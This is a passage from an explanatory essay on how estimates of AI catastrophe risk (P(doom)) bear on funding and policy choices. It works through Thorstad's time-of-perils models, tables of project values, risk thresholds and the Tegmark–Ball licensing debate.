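Between those thresholds, each country wants to pause only if the other will, so the outcome depends on whether they can trust each other. When one country is well ahead, it may have reason to pause while its rival still has reason to race, which is what critics of a one-sided pause fear. Both thresholds are lower if losing a race that ends safely is less bad.

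The size of the accident risk does matter in this model. If racing carried a 1% risk instead of 15%, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 3.8. A country that thought a catastrophe three times as bad as a safe win is good would then race, even against a rival that had paused. This is another reason to doubt that anything above 1% settles the question. (In the model a smaller risk also means a smaller gain in speed, so the comparison isn't a pure change in danger.)

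The model has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute. It treats each country as a single actor that chooses once, and it leaves out what the loser might build afterwards. Its thresholds are more useful for showing what the decision depends on than for advising a government.

Whether racing raises the risk also depends heavily on how rivals would react. The usual case for racing is based on a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well. This could change the second official's answer. If his country's racing spurred its rivals on so much that it removed only a twentieth of the risk from them, it would cut that risk by 0.8 points but raise the risk of accidents by 1 point, so he should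 oppose racing too.

### When pessimism favours a gamble

The overall level of risk can determine whether a large enough gamble raises or lowers the chance of survival on average. Suppose a drastic plan is equally likely to add 2 to the log-odds of survival or subtract 2, multiplying or dividing the odds by about 7.4. The last column of the table gives the probability of success the plan would need under the break-even rule.

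| Chance of survival now | If the plan works | If it backfires | Average | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 0.1% | 3.5% | 13% |
| 10% | 45.1% | 1.5% | 23.3% | 20% |
| 50% | 88.1% | 11.9% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 54.9% | 76.7% | 80% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 93.1% | 96.5% | 87% |

An action can do little to lower a 1% chance of survival or to raise a 99% chance. A pessimist can therefore reasonably support a desperate measure that an optimist should try to stop. This difference matters much less for an ordinary grant. If the push were 0.02 either way, the required chance of success would stay within about half a percentage point of 50% at every level in the table.

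Although Yudkowsky is pessimistic, he warned strongly against desperate plans, and part of his warning concerns $q$. He wrote that in a complicated, untested field, a plan that looks 40% likely to work has no real chance, and one that looks certain to succeed even to him might have a 50% chance. He offered no data for those numbers, and anyone who took them literally would never try anything bold, but it is sensible to adjust estimates of $q$ downwards. A pessimist who needs only a 13% chance of success might back a plan that looks 40% likely to work, and if its real chance is close to zero, she would make survival less likely.

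Yudkowsky also thought such plans were usually harmful, because the people who invent them tend to answer every objection by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. That answer can justify accepting a lower chance of success, but it isn't evidence that the plan has even that chance. Someone who reasons this way might, for example, lie to the public to prevent panic. Yudkowsky objected that if good people lied, nobody could rely on what they said, and they could no longer coordinate with each other or anyone else.

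His warning about convenient assumptions also applies here, because a desperate plan often depends on one particular miracle. He added that such plans take people and money away from efforts that could benefit from other kinds of luck.

The logistic curve gives some support to this. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 96% chance that the risk is 99.9%, and a 4% chance that the problem is easier than it looks and the risk is only 20%. Her P(doom) is about 97%. If she were certain that the risk was 97%, the gamble would raise the chance of survival from about 3% to 10%. With her actual beliefs, it lowers the chance from 3.3% to 3.0%, because almost all of that chance comes from the case where the problem is easier, and there the gamble cuts the chance of survival from 80% to 66% on average.

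## Work out what a reduction is worth when other risks remain

Preventing an AI catastrophe does lasting good only if nothing else destroys humanity soon afterwards. Suppose humanity faces two independent risks, $a$ from AI and $b$ from engineered pandemics. It survives both with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$, so cutting the pandemic risk by one percentage point adds $1-a$ points to the chance of survival. That is 0.9 points if the AI risk is 10%, but only 0.1 points if the AI risk is 90%, because AI would then destroy humanity nine times out of ten anyway.

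A higher P(doom) from AI therefore lowers the value of pandemic work. The value of AI work is likewise multiplied by $1-b$, which depends on the other risks. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten. If the AI risk is independent of the others, the others together come to about 7%, so each percentage point that a project takes off the AI risk adds about 0.93 percentage points to the chance of survival. This multiplier is the same for every project on AI risk, so it doesn't change their ranking.

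Between different risks, the discounts favour work on the larger one. With an AI risk of 90% and a pandemic risk of 10%, a point off the AI risk adds 0.9 points of survival and a point off the pandemic risk adds 0.1. If neither risk is above 10%, both discounts lie between 0.9 and 1 and will seldom change a ranking. (The risks may not be independent. If the same incompetent governments would let both disasters happen, people who escape one are more likely than average to die in the other, and the discounts are larger.)

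### The same risk in every century

Later risks discount present work in the same way, and there could be a great many of them. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, studied this with a model that he took from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives is worth $v$. Every century carries the same risk $r$ of extinction, after which there is no more value. Humanity survives one century with probability $1-r$, two with probability $(1-r)^2$, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

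$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

With a 20% risk per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. With a 0.1% risk, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project lowers the risk in this century only. If humanity gets through the century, it has the century's value $v$ and a future still worth $v(1-r)/r$, which add up to $v/r$. This is the $V$, or stakes, in the rule for comparing actions. A project that removes a fraction $f$ of the risk raises the chance of survival by $fr$, so it is worth

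$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

The risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century. When the risk is higher, the project removes more of it but saves a shorter future, and in this model the two effects balance exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century.

If the project instead cuts the risk by an absolute amount $d$, it is worth $dv/r$, which falls as the risk rises. A cut of 0.1 percentage points should be worth 0.005 centuries to a pessimist who puts the risk at 20%, and 0.5 centuries, a hundred times as much, to an optimist who puts it at 0.2%.

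*High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, uses this result to challenge the common view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Thorstad argues that a high risk tends to weaken this view, although people often cite high risk to support it. He grants his opponents that future people matter as much as present ones and that the right choice maximises expected value, so they can't answer him by rejecting his ethical assumptions.

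They might object that later centuries could be much better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives. Thorstad tried several rates of growth in value. If the $N$th century is worth $N$ times as much as the present one, removing a fraction $f$ of this century's risk is worth $fv/r$. If it is worth $N^2$ times as much, the result is $fv(2-r)/r^2$. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, in multiples of the present century's value.

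| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth makes the project more valuable at every level of risk, but far more so under the optimist's estimate, because humanity has to survive a long time to reach the best centuries. Cubic growth would fit a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction at a steady speed. Thorstad thinks this is a lot to assume, since demographers expect the human population to shrink.

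A project might also have lasting effects. Removing all risk for the next $N$ centuries is worth only $N$ centuries in the basic model. Removing a fraction $f$ of the risk in every future century is worth

$$\frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{v}{r}$$

At a 20% risk, permanently cutting the risk by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. These benefits are large but not astronomical, and no funder knows how to buy the larger cut.

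### If the danger passes

People who worry about AI don't usually expect a 20% risk in every century. Many accept the time of perils hypothesis, which is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets discovering technologies that could destroy them, with only some learning to limit the use of those technologies in time.

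Suppose the risk is $r$ per century for $N$ centuries, including this one, and $r_l$ per century after that. Removing a fraction $f$ of this century's risk is then worth

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + f\,r(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}$$

The term before the plus sign is the value the project adds during the perilous centuries, and it is never more than $v$. The term after it is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. *High risk, low reward* gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the risk during the peril is 20% per century.

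| Risk per century afterwards | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If the period of peril lasts two centuries and the risk afterwards is 0.1%, the project is worth 16 centuries. (The paper's prose gives 160, but its table and formula give 16.) If the period lasts fifty centuries, the project is worth a tenth of a century, however safe the world becomes later, because humanity will almost certainly not survive that long.

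Thorstad compares this to the situation of a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for the weekend, she should give up a lot to survive today. If it lasts all year, she has almost no chance of surviving it and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

### A short peril favours the pessimist

The results are quite different if this century is the only dangerous one. Surviving it secures a future worth $v/r_l$, including this century, regardless of the present risk $r$. An absolute cut of $d$ is therefore worth $dv/r_l$ at any level of $r$. A relative cut of $f$ is worth $frv/r_l$, which rises in proportion to $r$, so a pessimist should value it more than an optimist does.

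With one more dangerous century, the main part of the value of a relative cut is instead proportional to $r(1-r)$, which is largest at a 50% risk. The factor $r$ appears because the same relative cut removes more risk when the risk is higher. The factor $1-r$ is the chance of surviving the next century, and it plays the same role as the AI risk did in the pandemic example. The next table uses a 0.1% risk per century after the peril ends and again gives values in centuries like this one.

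| Risk during the peril | Remove a tenth, 1 century of peril | Cut by 1 point, 1 century | Remove a tenth, 2 centuries | Cut by 1 point, 2 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 10 | 2.0 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 9.1 | 1.0 |

The main part of the value of a relative cut in risk generally peaks when the risk per century is about one divided by the number of dangerous centuries. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the peak is at about 10% per century. Above that, the more pessimistic the estimate of risk, the less the same relative cut is worth.

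These cases show that Thorstad's basic model uses $r$ for both the risk in this century, which a project cuts, and the risk in each later century, which shortens the future. Only the later risk reduces the value of a given absolute cut, so a high risk now makes the cut less valuable only if it is a sign that the risk will stay high.

Two funders who both put the risk this century at 40% can therefore disagree about how much reducing it is worth. If one of them expects a 40% risk in every later century too, getting through this one is worth 2.5 centuries to her. If the other expects the risk to fall to 0.1% per century, getting through this one is worth 1,000 centuries. A project that cuts this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is then worth 400 times as much to the second funder. But both should rank projects that cut only this century's risk in the same order.

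### Will the danger pass?

Pessimists think existential risk is high because new technologies are so destructive. Thorstad points out that later technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning might suggest that the risk will rise. He considers three reasons for expecting it to fall and finds none of them convincing.

One reason the risk might fall is that humanity will become wiser. For example, countries might unite and care about everyone's safety, not just their own citizens'. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting with everyone else would give their governments at most twenty times as many people to protect. A fall in risk from 20% to 0.1% is a 200-fold reduction, and it isn't clear that a government with twenty times the incentive would achieve that.

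Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more developed argument with an economic model. As people get richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so they should move workers and research into safety. In the model, risk first rises with economic growth and then falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has two main objections. First, the model treats consumption as the cause of risk, whereas the dangers of AI and engineered diseases come mostly from technology itself. Second, it assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety. In practice, each country would rather let others pay, and pessimists complain that the world spends far too little.

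Others hope that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. This would help with asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand. Thorstad doubts that an AI system able to take over the Earth would be stopped by a few colonists on Mars.

These objections seem right, and they show that nobody has made a strong case that greater wisdom, wealth or space travel would cause a drop of the required size. But that doesn't make such a drop very unlikely.

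### Safe AI could end the danger

Thorstad doesn't try to answer the most important reply for anyone worried about AI, which is that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage the other risks. *High risk, low reward* acknowledges this possibility in a footnote but leaves the question open because an answer would depend on too many disputes about AI. Thorstad said much the same in discussion with readers, and was happy for them to take his argument as undecided on that point.

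This is a large exception, because the two beliefs often go together. Somebody whose P(doom) is high because she thinks superintelligence could overpower every government on Earth has some reason to think that a safe superintelligence could prevent engineered pandemics and nuclear wars. A reader who came to agree that Thorstad should have addressed this possibility still called it "severely unproven".

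*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, adds that AI differs from dangers such as nuclear war. The risk of nuclear war lasts as long as the weapons exist, so the total risk grows over time. Superintelligence might arrive only once. If humanity gets through that transition, or if superintelligence is impossible, there may be no similar danger in the next century. The reply concedes that some risk could remain after a successful transition, unless a benign system gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors.

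That last condition is hard to meet. A system with a permanent advantage could also serve a dictator, and some people would count that as an existential catastrophe. If several developers build superintelligence at different times, humanity may have to get through more than one transition.

The value of surviving this century also depends on how humanity survives. Suppose that building safe AI this century would reduce the risk in each later century to 0.1%, while surviving through a ban would leave it at 20%. Surviving this century would then be worth an expected 1,000 centuries in the first case and five in the second. Moving one percentage point of probability from catastrophe to safe AI would therefore do 200 times as much good as moving it from catastrophe to survival through a ban.

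A ban is worth more than that if people use the time well. Suppose a ban lasts for a century and then gives humanity a 50% chance of building safe AI, and otherwise humanity goes extinct. Surviving through the ban is then worth about 501 centuries, and safe AI this century is only about twice as good. An official comparing a ban with support for safety research would need to estimate what each is likely to lead to, which she couldn't work out from her P(doom) for this century.

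### When nobody knows the later risk

Thorstad's results assume that the later risk has a known value. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, similarly assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction every year. At that rate, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century, which seems reasonable. But as *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes, it also has a 99.3% chance of going extinct within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000. We don't have nearly enough evidence to be that confident of extinction.

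Uncertainty about the annual risk drastically changes humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure of 0.1% is at least ten times too high. Suppose a person finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally plausible. Humanity's chance of surviving that long is one in 22,000 if the annual risk is 0.1% and 37% if it is 0.01%, so her overall estimate is about 18%. Almost all of that 18% comes from the possibility that the risk is 0.01%, because at 0.1% humanity hardly ever lasts that long.

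The same thing happens to the value of reducing risk. The reply to Thorstad guesses that there is a 5 or 10% chance that something, such as a benign superintelligence, secures humanity's long-term survival. Take the 10%, and suppose it means a 0.1% risk per century after this one. In the remaining 90% of cases, the risk is 20% in every century. The average value of getting through this century is then

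$$0.9 \times 5v + 0.1 \times 1{,}000v = 104.5v$$

This value is a tenth of what a firm believer in the time of perils would calculate, but about 21 times what the constant-risk model gives. The hopeful case accounts for 96% of the value.

The writer offers the 5 to 10% as a subjective judgement. When a reader asked why it wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the only answer was that 0.5% felt too low, which is weak support for such an important number. Still, the constant-risk model gives roughly the right answer only if we should be extremely confident that the danger will never pass. Even if the chance of it passing were 0.5%, getting through this century would be worth almost ten centuries, twice as much as in that model.

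Thorstad has conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance of a sufficiently strong time of perils can make risk reduction astronomically valuable on many assumptions. He describes his approach as "shedding zeroes" from the estimates. This is a more modest aim than refuting the whole case at once, and his argument achieves it. But the result can then depend almost entirely on a very small probability that nobody knows how to estimate. If someone thought every constant risk between 0 and 100% per century equally likely, the average of $v/r$ would be infinite, because risks close to zero contribute so much.

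*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) also rejects Thorstad's conclusion and gives $10^{52}$ as an example of how many people the future could contain. Even a tiny chance of a future that large outweighs everything else in the calculation. Readers who object to Pascal's muggings may distrust this reasoning too, though the small chance here concerns how large the future is, not whether the project reduces the risk.

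The constant-risk model is also inconsistent with many people's P(doom). A 20% risk in every century adds up to an 89% chance of extinction within a thousand years and near-certainty in the long run. Anyone who gives a 20% chance that AI *ever* causes extinction must therefore expect the danger from AI to fade. They might still expect other dangers to remain, so their figure doesn't determine how much the future is worth.

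### Changing risks and lasting effects

Models that measure time in whole centuries are of little use for evaluating a law that a new government might repeal in five years. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán rebuilt the model in years and let the risk change in any way over time. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published the report in a series on whether people who maximise expected value should put existential risk above everything else.

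The model lets the user choose how long the project's effect lasts, which Muñoz Morán calls its persistence. In one example, the annual risk is about 0.22% for the first hundred years, or about 20% over the century, and 0.01% after that. In this example, the world ends after 10,000 years in any case. A project that halves the risk for five years is then worth about 28.6 years of a world like ours.

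A more realistic project would do far less than halve the risk. The report's main comparison uses one that removes a ten-thousandth of the existing risk. If the effect lasts for five years and every year of survival is equally valuable, the results are as follows:

- With a constant risk, the project is worth 0.0005 years of the present world, or a little over four hours.
- In the time of perils, it is worth 0.0089 years, or about three days.
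- If humanity must get through two perilous periods with a safe period between them, it is worth 0.0073 years, about 18% less than with one.
- If the risk declines gradually from its starting level, it is worth 0.0005 years, about the same as with a constant risk.

The assumption about growth matters much more than any of these. If value grows cubically, the same project in the time of perils is worth about 54,600 years, roughly six million times as much as without growth.

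A project is also worth more the longer its effect lasts, but each extra year adds less. With constant risk and no growth, extending the effect from five years to 50 makes the project 9.5 times as valuable. Extending it from 500 years to 2,000 adds less than 50%, because humanity may well be extinct before the extra years arrive. Muñoz Morán suspects that effects seldom last more than 50 years, because political and technical changes wear them down and somebody else might have done the same thing a few years later.

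How long the high risk lasts can even change which of two projects is better. Suppose the present risk is 20% per century. Project A removes a tenth of only this century's risk, while Project B removes a twentieth of the risk in each of the next five centuries. If the risk stays at 20%, B is worth about 0.17 centuries and A only 0.1. If the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, A is worth 20 centuries and B about 10, because most of B's reductions come after the risk has already fallen. The funder's probability of catastrophe this century is 20% in both cases, but she should choose B in the first and A in the second.

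Muñoz Morán also shows that, in all the cases he considers, the value of the future is finite as long as the risk settles at some level above zero. The funder can therefore compare the projects even if she sets no limit on how long humanity might last.

### Errors in other estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applied the same ideas to other people's well-known calculations. (The journal *Ethics* published the paper in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.) In one of these calculations, the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed that Earth could support $10^{16}$ future lives over the next billion years, and concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

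The multiplication is correct if the cut applies to the total risk over the whole billion years. But Thorstad points out that humanity would need an average risk of no more than about two in a million per century to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long. If the risk is now 15 or 20% per century, a cut that sounds tiny requires later generations to be extremely careful. Each generation would have to make sacrifices mainly for people not yet born, and nobody alive today could punish them for refusing.

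How much this matters depends on the earlier dispute over whether the danger will pass. If it passes after this century, lowering the present risk by a millionth of a percentage point lowers the total risk by nearly as much, and Bostrom's figure is close to right. If it never passes, present generations can do almost nothing to change the total risk.

In Thorstad's other main example, ignoring background risk distorts an estimate for a single danger. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk from biological catastrophes. They assumed that ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years if no such catastrophe happened. In their most pessimistic case, where the biological risk is 2% per century, saving a year of life costs 12.5 cents. Thorstad added other dangers, bringing the total risk to 20% per century, and the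 cost rose to $50. When he also assumed that the money would reduce the risk only in this century, the cost rose to $250. For comparison, he puts the cost of saving a year of life through the best global health charities at about $100.

In this example, a high P(doom) from AI would be part of the background risk and would make work on biological threats look less valuable. Thorstad notes that people who argue that existential risk is high in order to attract money for reducing it may therefore be helping their opponents. He adds in a footnote that his calculation ignores how a different level of background risk might also change how easy the risk is to reduce.

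He also thinks such calculations confuse the number of people a planet could support with the number who will actually live there. Women now have about 2.3 children each on average, compared with more than five in 1965. If the average settles at 1.66, one projection implies that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills humanity. (The projection would be far too low if people create large numbers of conscious digital minds.)

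A less valuable future lowers the stakes, but it also weakens Thorstad's argument about pessimism. Suppose each century is worth half as much as the one before it. Getting through this century is then worth 1.67 centuries to a pessimist who puts the risk at 20% per century, and just under two to an optimist who puts it at 0.2%. The optimist therefore values a one-percentage-point cut in this century's risk only about 20% more than the pessimist does. If every century were equally valuable, the optimist would value that cut a hundred times as much. The gap is smaller here because most of the value comes soon, so it matters much less whether humanity survives for thousands of centuries.

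### Making the future better

In all these models, a project can't change the value of each surviving century. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, argues against Bostrom's rule that people who want to do the most good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. It claims that even someone who cares mainly about the distant future has many other options that are about as good. Whether that is right depends partly on how likely events in our lifetimes are to have very long-lasting effects.

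Here the risk of catastrophe does help to compare projects. Suppose one project cuts the risk by one percentage point, and another makes every future in which humanity survives 1% better. The second project does nothing if humanity dies out, so its value is $1-r$ times that of the first, where $r$ is the risk of catastrophe. At a 10% risk it is worth nine-tenths as much, and at a 90% risk only a tenth as much. If the two cost the same, the pessimist has a much stronger reason to work on survival. The total value of the future doesn't affect this choice, because it multiplies the benefits of both projects.

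## Test whether a different overall probability would change the choice

The level of risk also matters in choices other than the one between survival and a better future, partly because no project can remove more risk than there is. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1%, even a perfect project lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points, and a realistic one lowers it by far less. An official who trusts that figure can reject some expensive policies without studying how they would work.

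### The level as a ceiling

The ceiling helps to set a budget. Jones estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, so removing a 0.1% risk is worth about $10,000 per person, or $3.4 trillion for roughly 340 million Americans. Removing a 0.01% risk is worth $340 billion. A programme that removes a hundredth of the risk is therefore worth $34 billion if the risk is 0.1% and $3.4 billion if it is 0.01%, so the government should pay $10 billion for it in the first case but not in the second.

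The overall probability also limits how much delay is worth accepting. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth (an invented figure) of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, so each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, eliminating a 0.01% risk would save 800,000 lives in expectation, so a delay that did this would be worth accepting only if it lasted less than about seven weeks. If the risk were 1%, the limit would be about 13 years.

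A risk analyst modelling AI risk for a doctorate started by looking for decision thresholds, the probabilities at which somebody would act differently. The analyst thought most people in policy discussions care about P(doom) because the higher it is, the more they would give up to reduce the risk.

### Is anything above 1% enough?

In *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, the writer harsimony argues that only one threshold matters. If the risk from AI is above 1%, AI is the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers all seem less likely than that to cause an existential catastrophe. Whether the risk is nearer 1% or 99% makes little difference, because people working on AI should try as many things as possible, quickly, in either case. Harsimony asks readers to name a project they would definitely reject at 1–10% but include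 at 90–99%, or the other way round.

Carl Shulman, who works on prioritisation, replied that his experience was the opposite. He said he would happily take "robust broadly credible values" for the probability instead of billions of dollars for reducing risk. He thought such values would help funders set budgets across causes, companies decide how long to delay a system for safety testing, and researchers decide whether advance preparations were worth the trouble.

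Shulman quoted a passage by Karnofsky that partly answers the essay's challenge. If there were good arguments that aligning AI will be very hard and will need "heroic coordination", funders could spend a huge amount on spreading those arguments and pushing for cooperation. If there were good arguments that alignment won't be so hard, they could help speed up AI development in the countries and companies most likely to make wise decisions. Speeding up a careful developer could therefore be an excellent project if alignment isn't so hard, but a terrible one if it is very hard. But Karnofsky was asking how hard alignment is, which is only one of the things that P(doom) combines.

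Harsimony replied to Shulman that, at any level of risk, they would want to fund every project possible, with resources roughly in proportion to how promising each one was. Another commenter pointed out that people don't even agree on the order of magnitude, since some put the risk well over 1% and others closer to 0.1%. Harsimony accepted that it was better to say that "precision beyond order-of-magnitude" doesn't matter.

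A third commenter compared humanity to a person in a car whose brakes have failed, heading for a cliff. Whether one minute or ten days remain matters a great deal, but the chance of dying in the fall only has to be large enough to worry about. This is a good argument for someone who faces no other danger. A foundation or a government does face others, and how much money and attention it should divert from them depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is.

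*How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* criticizes Shulman's reply for not naming any thresholds. As a made-up example, it says he could have written that a probability below 2% favors racing to build AGI with less concern about accidents, one between 2% and 10% leaves racing as a last resort, and one above 10% rules it out. It also says that Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, and that it is unclear whether this changed any of his recommendations. The increase would have ruled out racing under the made-up thresholds, where 5% left it as a last resort, but would have changed nothing if the only threshold were 1%.

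### Three projects

To find the thresholds, a funder has to compare particular projects. Suppose she can afford one of three, all with invented effects:

- Project A removes 2% of whatever risk AI poses.
- Project B removes 1% of it.
- Project C cuts the risk of an engineered pandemic by 0.1 percentage points.

If the AI risk is $r$, A adds $0.02r$ to the chance of survival and B adds $0.01r$. Project C adds only $0.001(1-r)$, because preventing a pandemic does no lasting good if AI destroys humanity anyway. (A and B need a similar discount for the pandemic risk, but it is negligible if that risk is small.)

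| AI risk | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 points | 0.01 points | 0.099 points |
| 10% | 0.2 points | 0.1 points | 0.09 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| 90% | 1.8 points | 0.9 points | 0.01 points |

Project A is twice as good as B at every level. But C beats A if

$$0.001(1-r) > 0.02r, \quad\text{or}\quad r < \frac{0.001}{0.021} \approx 4.8\%$$

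and by the same reasoning C beats B if the AI risk is below about 9.1%.

A better estimate of the overall probability matters if the range the funder finds plausible crosses one of these thresholds. If she is sure the AI risk is between 10% and 90%, she should choose A, even though its benefit is nine times as large at 90% as at 10%. If she thinks the risk could be anywhere between 1% and 10%, she has a reason to find out more.

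If the AI risk is 1%, C does five times as much good as A. This could be true even if the total pandemic risk were only 0.5%, since C would then remove a fifth of it. Harsimony agreed with a commenter that the largest risk isn't always the best one to work on.

Different projects also have different thresholds. If C cut the pandemic risk by one percentage point, it would beat A whenever the AI risk was below 33%. If C cut it by 0.01 points, it would beat A only when the AI risk was below about 0.5%. So a rule that 1% is always enough, or that only the order of magnitude matters, can be wrong for a particular pair of projects.

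### Do the numbers explain the disagreements?

Liron Shapira hosted a debate about banning superintelligence in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, an episode of his podcast Doom Debates released on 21 November 2025. He concluded that the two men's policies were "totally downstream" of how likely they thought doom was.

Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to prove to independent experts that a powerful system is safe before they can release it, much as drug companies do. He thinks humanity has a more than 90% chance of losing control without such a requirement. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, put the chance of AI systems taking control and killing large numbers of people at "0.01% or something like that". Shapira predicted that if both men moved their estimates to 25% or 40%, they would start to have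 very similar policy ideas.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. Tegmark gave the chance of losing control, while Ball gave the chance of a takeover with mass killing. Tegmark's figure also applies only if governments don't regulate, and he said he was "quite optimistic" because he expects China not to let anyone build something that could overthrow its government, and he sees more US security officials starting to view superintelligence as a threat. But the definitions can't explain most of a gap that large, since Ball plainly considers a takeover very unlikely.

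Several of Ball's other reasons for opposing Tegmark's plan don't depend on a P(doom) of 0.01%. He thought a licensing system might make AI less safe and slow innovation, because regulators would build today's assumptions into rules that are hard to change. He also feared that officials would block useful systems to protect jobs. His nightmare was tyranny, which he thought licensing could make substantially more likely. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he also said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive".

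Whether the number matters depends on what licensing would do. Suppose licensing would halve the risk of an AI takeover but make tyranny one percentage point more likely, and that tyranny is a tenth as bad as a takeover. The extra risk of tyranny is then as bad as 0.1 percentage points of takeover risk, so licensing is worthwhile if the takeover risk is above 0.2%. Ball's figure is below that and Tegmark's is far above it, so Shapira would be right. Now suppose licensing would instead raise the takeover risk by a tenth, as Ball's worry about safety suggests it might. Ball should then oppose licensing even more strongly if his P(doom) rises to 40%.

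Ball's remarks give Shapira some support. Ball accepted that lawsuits can't deal with a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible, and that this is a classic case for government action. His objection was that he hadn't seen persuasive evidence of how AI would cause extinction. If such evidence appeared, he might well change his mind about some regulation. But we can't conclude from this one debate that their different probabilities cause their disagreement about regulation, because some other belief could explain both. For example, Ball thinks society adapts well to new technology, which would give him a low P(doom) and also make him prefer to regulate after problems appear.

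Even an extreme probability can leave the choice of policy open. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira debated a later guest, a techno-optimist who called his P(doom) "literally zero", and still had to ask him why he didn't favor developing AI as fast as possible. The guest also gave a 5% chance that people will have replaced all human bodies with a silicon substrate by 2050, which some listeners would call doom.

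Somebody's overall probability can settle which conversation to have with them. Shapira agrees that if everyone's estimate were between 10% and 90%, debating whether 30% or 70% was better would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range, so he asks each guest for an estimate to find out whether they do. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends using the number in the same way with people who work at leading AI companies. It suggests explaining the basic arguments to somebody who says less than 1%, and discussing what a person in that job should do with somebody who says 80%.

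### When nobody can trust the estimate

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use these numbers at all. They say a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, must be able to justify this to the public. They don't object to companies or other private decision-makers using the numbers.

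They see three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can extrapolate from similar past events, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened. She can deduce the probability from a theory, as scientists partly do for asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Or she can ask people to trust her judgement because of her record.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's track record is nearly useless for judging their estimates of rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The first would need to make about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. So someone who puts every one-in-a-million risk at 1% could have an excellent record.

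They also point to a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record on other questions) spent months trying to persuade each other. Few people changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The middle half of the superforecasters put it between almost zero and 1%, with a median of 0.38%.

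This spread matters for some choices and not for others. The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', yet a funder who adopted either one would choose C over A. If she trusted the superforecasters, she would choose C anywhere in their middle range. If she trusted the AI experts, their middle range would cross both of her thresholds. (She would need higher figures if she also counted existential catastrophes that leave people alive.)

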